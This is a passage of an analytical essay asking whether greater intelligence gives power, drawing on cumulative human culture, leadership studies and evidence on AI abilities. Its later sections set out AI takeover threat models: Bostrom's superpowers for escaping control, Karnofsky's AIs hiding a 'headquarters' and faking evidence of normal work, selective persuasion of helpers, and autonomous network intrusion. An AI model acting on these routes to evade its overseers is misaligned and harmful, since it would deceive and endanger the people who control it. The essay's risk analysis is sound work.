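The Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland are a better case, because they already knew how to live in the Arctic. In the 1820s an epidemic apparently killed the group's older and more knowledgeable members, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions. The group then had no kayaks, fishing spears or bows for about 40 years. They remembered these tools but couldn't work out how to make them. Around 1862 migrants from Baffin Island brought the tools back, the Polar Inuit adopted them at once, and their numbers grew.

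People can also benefit from a practice without understanding it. Bitter manioc, a root crop, contains cyanide, and people make it edible by leaching and toasting it for a long time. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture*, a 2020 paper by Richerson and Boyd, notes that small amounts of the poison cause serious harm over time but have no taste. A clever cook who relied on taste might skip the later steps and slowly poison the family. In Fiji, food taboos keep pregnant women away from the fish most likely to poison them, but the women give different reasons for the taboos.

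People can also develop new tools while only partly understanding what they are doing. In 1824 a Greenlandic hunter named Jens Reimer, imitating a ship's rudder, fixed a wooden plate to the stern of his kayak to keep it on course while he aimed a gun. The plate was noisy and tended to come loose. Younger hunters copied it badly and, out of embarrassment, hid their crude versions below the waterline, where they turned out to work. Small improvements over the next fifty years produced the modern kayak keel.

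Pinker disagrees with Boyd's group less than the titles of their papers suggest. Pinker includes language and cooperation in the cognitive niche, and says that some of the armadillo hunters' skill came from earlier generations. The explanation Boyd's group gives still requires somebody to notice that the hidden plate works. They differ over how much one mind can do with little inherited knowledge, and the case of the Polar Inuit suggests that it can't do much.

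### Comparing children with apes

*Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) tested the two explanations more directly. If humans simply have more general intelligence than apes, young children should do better than apes at every kind of task. If humans have a special talent for learning from others, children should be ahead mainly in social tasks, at least before school has had much effect.

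The team gave 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. Testing took three to five hours per participant, spread over several days. The physical tasks covered space, quantities and causes, such as tracking a hidden reward when its container moved, or using a stick to reach a reward. The social tasks included copying a solution, understanding a pointing gesture and working out what someone was trying to do.

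| Group | Physical tasks correct | Social tasks correct |
|---|---|---|
| Children | about 68% | about 74% |
| Chimpanzees | about 68% | 33–36% |
| Orangutans | about 59% | 33–36% |

Chimpanzees did better than the children at adding quantities and using the stick, while the children did better at the other tasks about causes. The children also did better on five of the six social tasks.

These results fit the cultural account well, but a human ran every test, which may have made the social tasks harder for apes. The children were also toddlers, while the chimpanzees were ten years old on average. Human adults are much better than chimpanzees at physical reasoning, and an experiment on toddlers can't show how much of that later gain comes from culture and how much from brain growth. The experiment does suggest that the human lead starts with learning from other people.

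### Population size and technology

If culture accumulates because people learn from one another, a larger group should have better technology. Henrich (2004) used Tasmania to make this argument in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia after the last ice age, and over about 8,000 years its people lost several useful skills, probably including how to make bone tools, fitted cold-weather clothing and fishing spears.

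In Henrich's model, everyone in a group of N learners tries to copy its most skilled member. Most copies come out worse than the original, but a few, through luck or insight, come out better. The group's average skill then changes in each generation by

Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Here α is how far a typical copy falls short, which is larger for harder skills, and β is how widely the copies vary. A bigger group has a better chance of producing an exceptional copy, which everyone can then learn from. Skill improves only if the number of learners, N, is above e^(α/β − 0.577). That threshold is about 1,700 learners if α is eight times β, and about 4,550 if α is nine times β. A group of 4,000 would therefore get better at the easier skill while gradually losing the harder one, even though its members are no less intelligent than anyone else.

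The anthropologists Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd tested the prediction in *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (2010). They compared the fishing and shellfish-gathering tools of ten Pacific island peoples around the time of first contact with Europeans. Ridley explains that they scored each tool by its number of working parts, so a stick for prying clams off a reef counted as one and a bamboo crab trap with a baited lever counted as 16. Islands with fewer people had simpler tools. The sample was small, however, and two earlier tests on mainland groups had found no such effect. Kline and Boyd replied that those tests lacked data on contact between groups, which matters because a small group can borrow from its neighbours.

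Vaesen, Collard and colleagues rejected this whole line of argument in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016). According to Leiden University's summary, *Population size fails to explain the evolution of complex culture* (2016), they argue that no data show modern behaviour emerging during a period of population growth, and that the Tasmanian record conflicts with the models. Henrich and others replied that these critics had ignored findings linking population size to rates of innovation.

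The dispute is still open, but it matters less for the gorilla argument than it may seem. Vaesen's group doubts that population size predicts how complex a people's tools are, but nobody in the dispute thinks one person could reinvent the kayak, the bow and the snow house in a lifetime. The evidence that humans depend on inherited knowledge is therefore much stronger than the evidence that doubling a population improves its tools.

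### What each explanation implies for AI

If individual reasoning made humans dominant, quality superintelligence is the main danger. A single system that surpassed people in reasoning by as much as people surpass chimpanzees could find ways round human defences faster than people could build new ones. If cumulative culture made humans dominant, a lone brilliant machine would be more like one of Franklin's officers, clever but without the knowledge it needs for its surroundings. The number of systems, how well they copy one another's discoveries and how much they remember would then matter more than how clever each one is.

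The evidence mostly supports a mixture of causes, with a large share for culture. This makes the lone genius scenario less plausible, but it is not reassuring about AI in general, because AI doesn't have to build a culture from nothing. Developers train language models on a large part of what people have written, so a new model starts with much of what humanity took thousands of years to learn. People acquire their culture slowly. Pinker cites data showing that men in foraging societies eat more than they produce until age 18, and produce the most at 32. A new copy of a trained model has the model's skills immediately, though whether copies can share what they learn later is a separate question.

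Still, written culture is incomplete. The Polar Inuit knew what a kayak was but couldn't make one, and many industrial skills may likewise exist mainly as know-how among the people who practise them. An AI would be better off than the Polar Inuit because it has detailed manuals and can ask experts, but it might still need experience that nobody has written down.

Humans also have access to the culture an AI would learn from. An AI that read everything people have written would match humanity's combined knowledge, but to get ahead it would have to add new knowledge faster than people could learn of it and use it. Unlike gorillas, which never had the chance to copy rifles, people can copy a published discovery, so an AI's lead in knowledge would partly depend on secrecy.

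Copying alone doesn't add knowledge either. Boyd's group describe a model in which imitators avoid the effort of learning for themselves but contribute nothing new. Imitation spreads until many people are copying behavior learned under conditions that no longer hold, and the population ends up no better adapted than one without imitators. Culture helps when people also test what they copy, keep small improvements and choose successful teachers. AI systems would have the same problem if they only repeated one another's output, but could avoid it by checking their ideas against code, proofs or experiments.

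Human dominance may also result from crossing a threshold. *The origins of human cumulative culture* argues that most of the mental abilities behind human culture also exist in other species to a lesser degree. A modest improvement in learning could then have had enormous effects by allowing knowledge to build up across generations. In Henrich's model, for example, a small change in α or N can turn steady loss into steady growth.

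If that is right, the gap between humans and gorillas is a poor guide to the gap between AI and humans. Humans are already past the threshold, so a smarter mind might accumulate knowledge faster without gaining the kind of advantage that humans have over animals that barely accumulate it. But there could be another threshold. Humans have greatly improved their tools and institutions but can't redesign their own brains, whereas an AI that could redesign itself could also accumulate improvements to its own mind.

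### How humanity's position differs from the gorillas'

People build AI systems and can shape their goals and test them before release, whereas gorillas had no such control over humans. Bostrom treats this as humanity's one advantage, since "we get to make the first move". Developers can also restrict a system's access or refuse to release it. An AI would at first depend on people to run the power stations and chip factories, while humans never depended on gorillas. But the first move helps only if developers know how to use it, and it becomes less useful once a system can copy itself to machines they don't control.

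Unlike gorillas, humans can also negotiate truces, threaten retaliation and form alliances. They can make treaties, pool their armies and use other AI systems to watch a dangerous one. But language also makes them vulnerable. An AI could try to bribe people to betray their group or persuade them that an enemy is a friend, which no human can do to a gorilla. Human conquerors have often won by recruiting allies among the peoples they conquered.

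The animals that prehistoric hunters wiped out had no warning and couldn't have used one. This is perhaps the most important difference between those animals and people facing a superhuman AI, because Pinker's explanation of human dominance depends on it. If a hunter devises a trap in a day and natural selection needs 10,000 years to produce a defence, the hunter is more than three million times faster. A mind that thinks 100 times as fast as a person would have a far smaller advantage over people, who can see an attack, discuss it and change their plans the same week. That could still be too slow against an attack that takes minutes, but people can prepare some defences in advance.

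Humans are far more intelligent than other animals but still do not control every species. People have spent centuries trying to get rid of rats and mosquitoes, which breed quickly, hide well and live almost everywhere. Gorillas are easier to control because they are few, large and slow to reproduce, and live in only a few forests. Humans are also large and slow to reproduce, but there are eight billion of them, spread across every continent. They would be harder to control than gorillas, unless an attacker could disrupt the farms, power grids and supply chains that keep so many people alive.

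Humans came to dominate gorillas while divided into rival tribes, kingdoms and companies that fought and traded with one another. This dominance was often a side effect of clearing land, and none of these groups needed a decisive strategic advantage over other humans to achieve it. The comparison therefore better fits a future in which many competing AI systems gradually push people aside than one in which a single system takes over the world.

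## Why the most intelligent people and organisations do not rule

One objection is that if intelligence gave power, the most intelligent people would control what happens to everyone else, as humans control what happens to gorillas, but they don't appear to run the world's governments.

Several well-known sceptics about AI risk have objected that intelligence does not guarantee power. In a 2016 talk, the software developer Maciej Cegłowski said that however well Stephen Hawking could predict his cat's behaviour, he could not make it get into its carrier if it refused. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, told *Time* in 2024 that the smartest people do not want to dominate others and are not in charge in international politics. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), Steven Pinker criticised writers on AI risk for treating intelligence as a miraculous substance that can achieve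 any goal.

LeCun's version of the argument is mostly about motive. If clever people don't seek power, their lack of it is poor evidence about whether they could win it. Cegłowski's Hawking example is about ability, but it is weaker than it looks, because Hawking could have asked an assistant to catch the cat. A mind needs some physical means of acting on the world, but other people can provide it.

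### Capability and power

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan develop the objection into a general theory. They define power as "the ability to modify one's environment" and argue that it matters more than intelligence. Like Boyd's group, they attribute the power of modern humans to accumulated knowledge and tools rather than biology.

Kapoor and Narayanan accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they deny that capable systems must become powerful. They want developers and users to restrict the power of these systems through audits, monitoring, automatic shut-offs and strict limits on what each system can access. They also argue that AI is not, in any useful sense, more intelligent than people who are using AI. Chess is an exception, because a human partner can hardly improve on the machine's moves, but they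 think few real tasks depend so heavily on fast calculation. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or persuading people to act against their own interests.

The distinction between capability and power is sound, but the comparison with people who use AI assumes that their AI works for them. That assumption is in dispute if the system they are trying to restrain is a copy of the one advising them. The argument about knowledge and tools can also support the opposite conclusion, because an AI could acquire both.

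In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor replied to critics that many limits on AI's power "are (and should be) external" to the systems, so an AI can't remove them by improving its own design. The phrase is both a description and a recommendation, and organisations may not follow the recommendation. For example, a bank that requires a human signature on every large payment could drop this external limit to save money. Narayanan and Kapoor also allow that their whole thesis might be wrong, and say this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

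In May 2026, replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, Kapoor and Narayanan separated two arguments that readers had often confused. Businesses adopt AI slowly because they have to build products, retrain staff and satisfy regulators. An attacker can skip all of this, so their case for safety depends on how well society defends itself. This concession is important because an AI system that tried to seize power would be an attacker. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, takes the opposite view of the technology as a whole, writing in *Import AI 458* (2026) that AI "cannot be treated as a normal technology" if it advances as much as he expects.

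### Studies of leaders

Swedish military records provide the best data for checking the claim that clever people do not rule. For decades the military tested the intelligence of almost every man at 18, so researchers can compare the scores of future leaders with those of nearly all other men of their generation.

The Swedish military scored conscripts from 1 to 9 on an intelligence test, and a psychologist rated the leadership potential of those who scored at least 5. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) linked these results to records of all Sweden's municipal politicians and national legislators. An earlier draft, which covered only municipal politicians, found that they were on average significantly smarter and better leaders than the population. The advantage remained after controlling for family background. Intelligence therefore seems to help people into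 office, although most Swedish councillors hold the post part-time and have modest powers.

*Are CEOs born leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, 2018) used the same military tests to study business leaders. Its sample was 1.3 million men born between 1951 and 1978, about 26,000 of whom ran a company at some point between 2004 and 2010. Besides intelligence, the study looked at height and "noncognitive ability", a psychologist's rating of qualities such as persistence, emotional stability and willingness to take responsibility. The table shows where the median chief executive of a large company (assets above about $1.3 billion) ranked in the population, and how much weight each trait carried in predicting who became a chief executive.

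| Trait at age 18 | Share of men scoring lower | Weight in selection |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive ability | 83% | 31% |
| Noncognitive ability | 92% | 58% |
| Height | 74% | 12% |
| All three combined | 95% | |

About one man in six was cleverer than the typical head of a large company. Personality mattered nearly twice as much as intelligence, and by the team's estimate an extra centimetre of height counted for as much as about 0.9 IQ points. Together, the three traits accounted for only about a tenth of these executives' extra pay. Still, 17 per cent of the executives were in the top 4 per cent for cognitive ability, more than four times the share in the population.

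Some research suggests that very high intelligence can be a handicap. *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?* (Antonakis, House and Simonton, 2017) found that ratings of managers' leadership rose with IQ up to about 120 and then fell. The sample was 379 mid-level managers in seven multinational companies (EHS Today, *Are You Too Smart for Your Own Good?*), and the negative association was statistically significant above an IQ of 128 (British Psychological Society). Managers above that level didn't use more harmful leadership styles, such as neglecting their staff, but they used effective ones less. The paper's explanation is that a leader far cleverer than the group may propose solutions too sophisticated for its members to follow. It puts the best IQ for a leader at about 1.2 standard deviations above the group's average.

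The study has two weaknesses as evidence about power. According to the University of Lausanne, it rests mainly on how subordinates saw their managers, not on objective performance. The sample also includes only people who were already managers. If companies promote some candidates for brilliance and others for social skills, the brilliant managers will tend to have weaker social skills, even if the two qualities are unrelated in the population. The Swedish data show no similar decline. Adams and colleagues found that chief executives' pay and company size rose steadily with the three traits, although the relationship was weak.

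### Why most powerful people are not exceptionally clever

Even if intelligence is a real advantage, very few powerful people should be geniuses. Suppose that ability and attained power both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.3. This figure is only for illustration. If both are measured in standard deviations from the average,

power = 0.3 × ability + everything else

where "everything else" includes luck, ambition, family, health and charm, and has a standard deviation of about 0.95. Someone 4 standard deviations above average in ability is then expected to be only 1.2 above average in power. That would put them ahead of nearly nine people in ten, which might describe a successful professor or a senior engineer.

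In a country of 10 million adults, about 320 people would be at least 4 standard deviations above average in ability, and about 13,500 would be at least 3 above average in power. Only about 11 people would be in both groups. The 320 would be about 26 times as likely as other people to be very powerful. They would still make up fewer than one in a thousand of the powerful, because far more people have less ability, and some of them might get lucky or try harder.

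In this example, the very powerful would on average be about 1 standard deviation above the mean in ability. The median chief executive of a large Swedish company is close to that, at the 83rd percentile, or 0.95 standard deviations above the mean. A world in which intelligence gives a substantial advantage would therefore look much like the actual one, and the shortage of geniuses in government is weak evidence against the claim that intelligence brings power.

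The sceptics are still right that people convert intelligence into power inefficiently. With a correlation of 0.3, differences in ability account for only 9 per cent of the variation in power. Whether the same would be true of an AI depends on why the correlation among people is so low.

### Three explanations for the weak link

One explanation is that people differ too little in intelligence for it to have much effect on who rules. A correlation depends on how widely people vary as well as on how much each extra unit of ability helps. If ability varied ten times as much in the example above, and everything else stayed the same, the correlation would rise from 0.3 to about 0.95. Luck and charm would matter as much as before, but differences in ability would account for most of the variation in outcomes. A mind far outside the human range could therefore have a very large advantage even though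 the correlation among humans is low.

This calculation assumes that each further unit of ability adds the same amount of power. Returns could diminish, for instance if a task needs only a certain amount of thought, or they could increase if a mind becomes able to do something no lesser mind can. Kapoor and Narayanan also doubt that different species can be placed on a single scale of intelligence, in which case "ten times as much" has no clear meaning. Studies of humans can't show how returns change beyond the human range, because they include no one outside it.

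Another explanation is that even a genius has one body and one lifetime. A brilliant lawyer can't work in every courtroom at once, and when she dies, nobody inherits her skill. A developer can run many copies of an AI system and keep them indefinitely. This difference is real but easy to overstate, because human rulers also have only one body each and employ other people to act for them. Their usual difficulty is getting thousands of employees to do what they want, and whether copies of an AI would be easier to direct is a separate question. Somebody also has to supply the compute to run the copies.

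Clever people may also mostly want things other than power. Einstein declined the presidency of Israel in 1952, though the post was largely ceremonial. Science Norway reports that Knüpfer and his colleagues suspect many of the smartest workers don't think a chief executive's pay is worth the pressure and uncertainty. But their own data limit how much this can explain. About 18,000 men in the sample had gone into management and had a better combination of traits than the median large-company chief executive. About 3,600 of them ran smaller companies. The rest held lower managerial posts and outnumbered large-company chief executives by more than 100 to one. Many of them presumably would have accepted promotion. Adams and colleagues conclude that preferences alone can't explain why some talented people don't reach the top.

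The scarcity of top positions is also partly responsible. A large company has one chief executive, so most managers who are qualified for the job will never get it, however able and ambitious they are. When many candidates are nearly equal, small differences and luck decide who wins, but this would not apply to a candidate far better than all the others.

### Organisations as collective intelligences

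Individuals rarely hold much power by themselves. Presidents and chief executives are powerful because they direct organisations, which can be seen as collective intelligences. No single person could design and build an airliner, but Boeing and Airbus do it routinely. Bostrom's collective superintelligence would have to far outperform every existing organisation, but the stronger organisations already rule countries and dominate markets. Their success is better evidence that intelligence can bring power than the careers of clever individuals are.

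This evidence is ambiguous, however, because states also depend on taxes, territory and armed force, and the organisations with the cleverest members are often not in charge. The laboratory at Los Alamos brought together many of the world's best physicists and built the atomic bomb, but the American government decided how to use it. In July 1945 the physicist Leo Szilard and about 70 other Manhattan Project scientists signed a petition urging restraint, which apparently never reached President Truman.

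No state or company has ever taken over the world, and internal conflict is one reason. The Mongols built the largest continuous land empire in history, but by 1260 two grandsons of Genghis Khan were fighting each other for the throne, and the empire broke into separate states. An organisation's members have their own ambitions, and they have more to gain from winning an internal struggle as the organisation grows.

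Communication also constrains organisations. Ten people can form 45 pairs, but 10,000 people can form about 50 million, so large organisations need hierarchies. With ten people under each manager, an organisation of about 100,000 has five steps between its lowest level and its head. If each step preserved 80 per cent of the important information, only about a third would reach the top. The people who make an organisation's decisions therefore lack much of what its members know.

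The most important constraint on intelligent people and organisations may be rivals of the same kind. Napoleon defeated Austria, Prussia and Russia between 1805 and 1807, largely through better organisation and command. Prussia then reformed its army, partly on French lines, and all three countries joined the coalition that defeated him at Leipzig in 1813. Companies face governments as well as competitors. Standard Oil once refined about 90 per cent of America's oil, but the Supreme Court ordered its break-up in 1911.

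These constraints may not apply as strongly to AI systems. A group of AI systems might have fewer internal conflicts than an empire, or lose less information than a bureaucracy, but it could still fail to dominate if its competitors had similar systems. No organisation in history has been nearly free of all three constraints, so the failures of past empires are a poor guide to what such an organisation could achieve.

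## The abilities that turn thinking into power

Even an AI system free of the limits on human leaders would need particular skills to gain power. In chapter 6 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom lists six skills that could help an AI take control of the world and calls them cognitive superpowers. The reading guide *Superintelligence 8* summarises their uses.

| Superpower | Use to an AI seeking control |
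|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Making itself more intelligent |
| Strategising | Reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition |
| Social manipulation | Escaping human control and winning support |
| Hacking | Stealing computers, money and infrastructure, or escaping |
| Technology research | Creating weapons, surveillance and space transport |
| Economic productivity | Earning money to spend on the takeover |

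Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation, so hacking better than any single human team isn't enough. This makes part of his argument true by definition, since an AI with the strategising superpower is one that could outplan everyone who opposed it. It is much less obvious how an AI would get that far ahead, or whether it could win with a smaller lead.

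The computer scientist Ernest Davis objected that Bostrom assumes a large gain in intelligence will bring an equally large gain in power. Brains grew much more before humans appeared than afterwards, and the earlier growth gave no animal comparable power. Bostrom thinks a superintelligence would stand to people as a person stands to a mouse, but Davis asked whether it might be more as an elephant stands to a mouse. The list of abilities partly answers this objection, because researchers can measure each ability without assuming anything about intelligence in general.

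### Winning by numbers

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2022 that AI wouldn't need any superpowers. His essay, Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, imagines an AI that can do whatever a person working remotely from a computer can do, and no more. He assumes that training it takes 10^30 computing operations and that running one copy takes 10^14 operations a second:

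10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years of work

With the amount of computing used to train the AI, the developer could run about 300 million copies of it for a year. That is over 1,000 times the staff of Google and about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more hardware, and research ways to run more copies on the same hardware.

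Both inputs are guesses based on a forecast for AI arriving around 2036, but the argument still works if they are far off. Even if each copy needed 100 times as much computing, there would be 3 million copies, more than all the active and reserve members of the American armed forces.

Because people could still switch off the servers, Karnofsky thinks the AIs would need a "headquarters", meaning property and computers that nobody could easily shut down. They might recruit human allies to rent it for them, or stay on the developer's machines and fake evidence that they were doing normal work. From there they could make money, develop weapons and break into other people's equipment until they were strong enough to fight.

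Karnofsky asks readers to suppose that the AIs would work together against humanity. *Some thoughts on AI could defeat all of us combined* objects that this assumes something like a central strategy engine that would keep an up-to-date picture of the world and direct all the AIs' actions. *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario* adds that the figure of hundreds of millions of AIs seems to leave out the likely geopolitical context. Governments would presumably take an interest in a company with a workforce that size long before the AIs turned on anyone.

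*Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, on the companion website to Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accepts that copies of today's models don't all work in harmony. But it points out that almost as soon as a developer releases a new model, it starts as many copies as it needs to meet demand. If a million copies of some future model could take over the world, a million copies would probably be running soon after its release. On this view, the number of copies will not limit AI, so the outcome depends on what each copy can do and how well the copies cooperate.

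### Whether one ability can buy the rest

*Not all capabilities will be created equal* proposes that people worried about AI should watch for "strategically superhuman" agents, which are better than the best groups of humans at strategic action in the real world. The relevant skills are those of outstanding chief executives, military officers and statesmen. They include predicting how people will behave, building coalitions, and acquiring resources over several years while adjusting the plan. An agent with these skills could be bad at nearly everything else, because it could pay people to do other tasks, such as solving a Rubik's Cube.

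Readers of Bostrom's chapter have made similar claims about other abilities. One comment on *Superintelligence 8* suggests that an AI with superhuman skill at manipulation could get human researchers to make it more intelligent. An AI that was good at hacking or business could also make enough money to hire them.

A commenter on the essay about strategic agents objected that a clever agent running on a laptop, with hardly any money, wouldn't achieve much. The author replied that such an agent would not be strategically superhuman, because the term covers only agents with the resources to act. This reply keeps the definition consistent but weakens the argument, since an ability that includes having resources can't explain how an AI would get them.

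North Korea is a useful test of how far one ability can go. According to the FBI, North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in 2025. Hacking brings in money that the country could hardly earn by trade, but North Korea is still poor and has few allies. A superhuman hacker might steal far more. But a conqueror also needs some things that money can't buy, such as an army that stays loyal when it is losing.

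When a plan requires several abilities, the weakest one limits its chance of success. Suppose a plan has five steps, each requiring a different ability, and an AI has a 99 per cent chance of success at four of them and a 10 per cent chance at the fifth. If the chances are independent, the whole plan works slightly less than 10 per cent of the time. Perfecting the four strong abilities would raise this only to 10 per cent, while doubling the chance of success at the fifth step would raise it to 19.

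An AI could avoid this limit by choosing a plan that doesn't use its weakest ability. It might steal what it needs if it is bad at persuasion, or bribe people if it is bad at hacking. So one outstanding ability could be enough if the AI can use it to get or replace everything else that some workable plan requires. There are fewer such plans when people have more defences.

### Persuasion

An AI that can't act directly could still gain power by persuading people who can. An engineer might give it access to more computers, an official might approve its proposals, and voters might oppose restrictions on it.

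The best measurements come from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, then discussed it by text, typically for about 14 minutes, with an AI model or a human persuader. They weren't told which it was. The table shows how much each kind of persuader moved their ratings, compared with a chat about something unrelated.

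| Persuader | Average shift (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | about 13 |

The debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them then spent another eight hours with a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have written in their place. Even so, no human persuader in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

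The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from how much it writes. Its average reply was 294 words long and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers restricted the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. Conversations with more checkable claims were more persuasive, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. In Bostrom's terms, this looks more like superhuman speed than superhuman quality.

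In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, while canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising funds for that charity raised it by 6.6 pence.

Giving away part of an unexpected pound is far from acting against one's core interests. An engineer who helps an AI escape could lose her job and go to prison. She would also have colleagues to consult, time to think and good reason to suspect a trick. Kapoor and Narayanan predicted that AI would not be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, and this experiment hardly tests that prediction. Hackenburg and colleagues themselves warn that their participants had volunteered for the conversations, that the stakes were low, and that the AI might not beat persuaders people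 already know and trust.

The effects also faded. Among people who answered a follow-up survey five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new donation. An AI that needed a lasting ally would have to keep talking to that person, and nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations would accumulate.

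But an AI wouldn't need to persuade most people. It could approach thousands and keep the few who agreed. If one person in 1,000 would help it and one in 100 would report the attempt, it could expect about ten reports before it found its first helper. In that case, skill at winning arguments would matter less than skill at choosing whom to approach, which the experiments didn't measure.

### Cyber operations

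Hacking could give an AI money, secrets, computers to run on, and control of machinery. It is also the most thoroughly tested of these abilities. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, and tests whether AI models can take them over without help.

The first of these ranges, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's model became the first to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed an average of 16 steps. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts in May. It also completed a second range, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10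 attempts.

In February, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete with 80 per cent reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did substantially better than that trend predicted. The exact rate of improvement is uncertain because only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

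Some people thought that Anthropic had exaggerated Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes their point that GPT-5.5 performed about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks. That is a good reason to doubt that Anthropic was far ahead of its rivals, but it doesn't show that either model was weak.

The simulated networks in the spring tests had no defenders, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

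That prediction was wrong. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that both models succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The models formed hypotheses about the network, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

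Zero Energy still differs from a real target in several ways. It had automated protection, but no team of people or AI systems responded to the attack. The network was small, had no real users and didn't use the cloud services that most organisations rely on. The models had a single narrow goal, and a configuration mistake gave them a better starting position than AISI had intended. OpenAI's usual safeguards against misuse were switched off, but this matters less here because an AI trying to seize power might not be subject to them.

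Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre as saying that the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. But he noted that many live networks may be less secure than the simulated one. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports AISI's view that the results are "a floor, not a ceiling". These statements are compatible because AISI has shown that the models can beat strong defences that don't change, but hasn't yet shown how they do against people who notice an attack and respond.

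An attacker who breaks into a computer can also lose control of it, because its owner can disconnect it, restore it from backups or replace it. An AI-powered hack in late 2026 disabled some online services of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions for days, according to Engadget, but it didn't give anyone control of the department. An attacker can turn a break-in into lasting power only by staying hidden, stealing something the owner can't take back, or doing damage faster than people can repair it.

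### Strategy

Strategic ability determines how well an AI would use its other abilities. An AI that was brilliant at hacking but had no plan might reveal itself by stealing something worthless. If it were also good at strategy, it would know which system to attack, when to wait and whom to choose as an ally.

This is also the hardest ability to measure, because a strategy may take years to succeed or fail and luck may decide the outcome. Researchers therefore mostly use simulations. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three leading models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. The models tried to deceive each other and reasoned at length about what their opponents believed. None ever chose to give way, and tactical nuclear weapons featured in about 95 per cent of the games.

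The deception is evidence of some strategic skill, but the refusal to compromise looks more like a weakness. A real leader who never backed down would sooner or later start a war that both sides lost. The models also played only against one another, so the games can't show whether the models would beat an experienced diplomat. And a model might behave differently if it believed the missiles were real.

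AI agents are also hard to study outside the laboratory. *AI as Strategist* (Mazarr, 2026) discusses Moltbook, an internet forum that opened in January 2026 and was supposedly only for AI agents. Many of the exchanges were authentic, but some participants turned out to be people pretending to be agents. A cunning plan posted on such a forum may therefore have come from a person.

Human opponents could also use AI for advice, and one commenter on *Not all capabilities will be created equal* suggested this might keep human groups ahead. The author agreed that this was possible in principle but expected AI agents to be able to copy most such improvements. There is too little evidence so far to tell whether strategy is AI's weakest ability or only its least tested.

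### Earning money

Money could buy an AI more computers, workers and political influence. In the donation experiment, the AI was much better than professionals at raising money, but all of the money went to Save the Children. Almost everything AI earns today also goes to somebody else, usually the company that sells it or the business that uses it. A developer's revenue is therefore a poor measure of its models' power, though it pays for more computers and more copies of the models.

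An AI can control money it doesn't own. Nick Leeson, a trader at Barings Bank, lost the bank £827 million through trades he hid from his employers, and it collapsed in 1995. A company that lets an AI agent trade or pay suppliers gives it similar discretion. So the amount an agent could spend before anyone noticed is a better measure of its financial power than the profit it makes.

Early trials of such control went badly. In 2025 Anthropic let Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month, choosing the stock and setting the prices. The shop lost money, partly because employees talked Claude into giving them discounts. Newer models did better later that year, but when *The Wall Street Journal* tried a similar setup in its newsroom, reporters persuaded the AI to give goods away. An AI that manages money needs to be able to resist persuasion as well as persuade others.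 These models are old by late 2026 standards, and their successors would probably be harder to fool.

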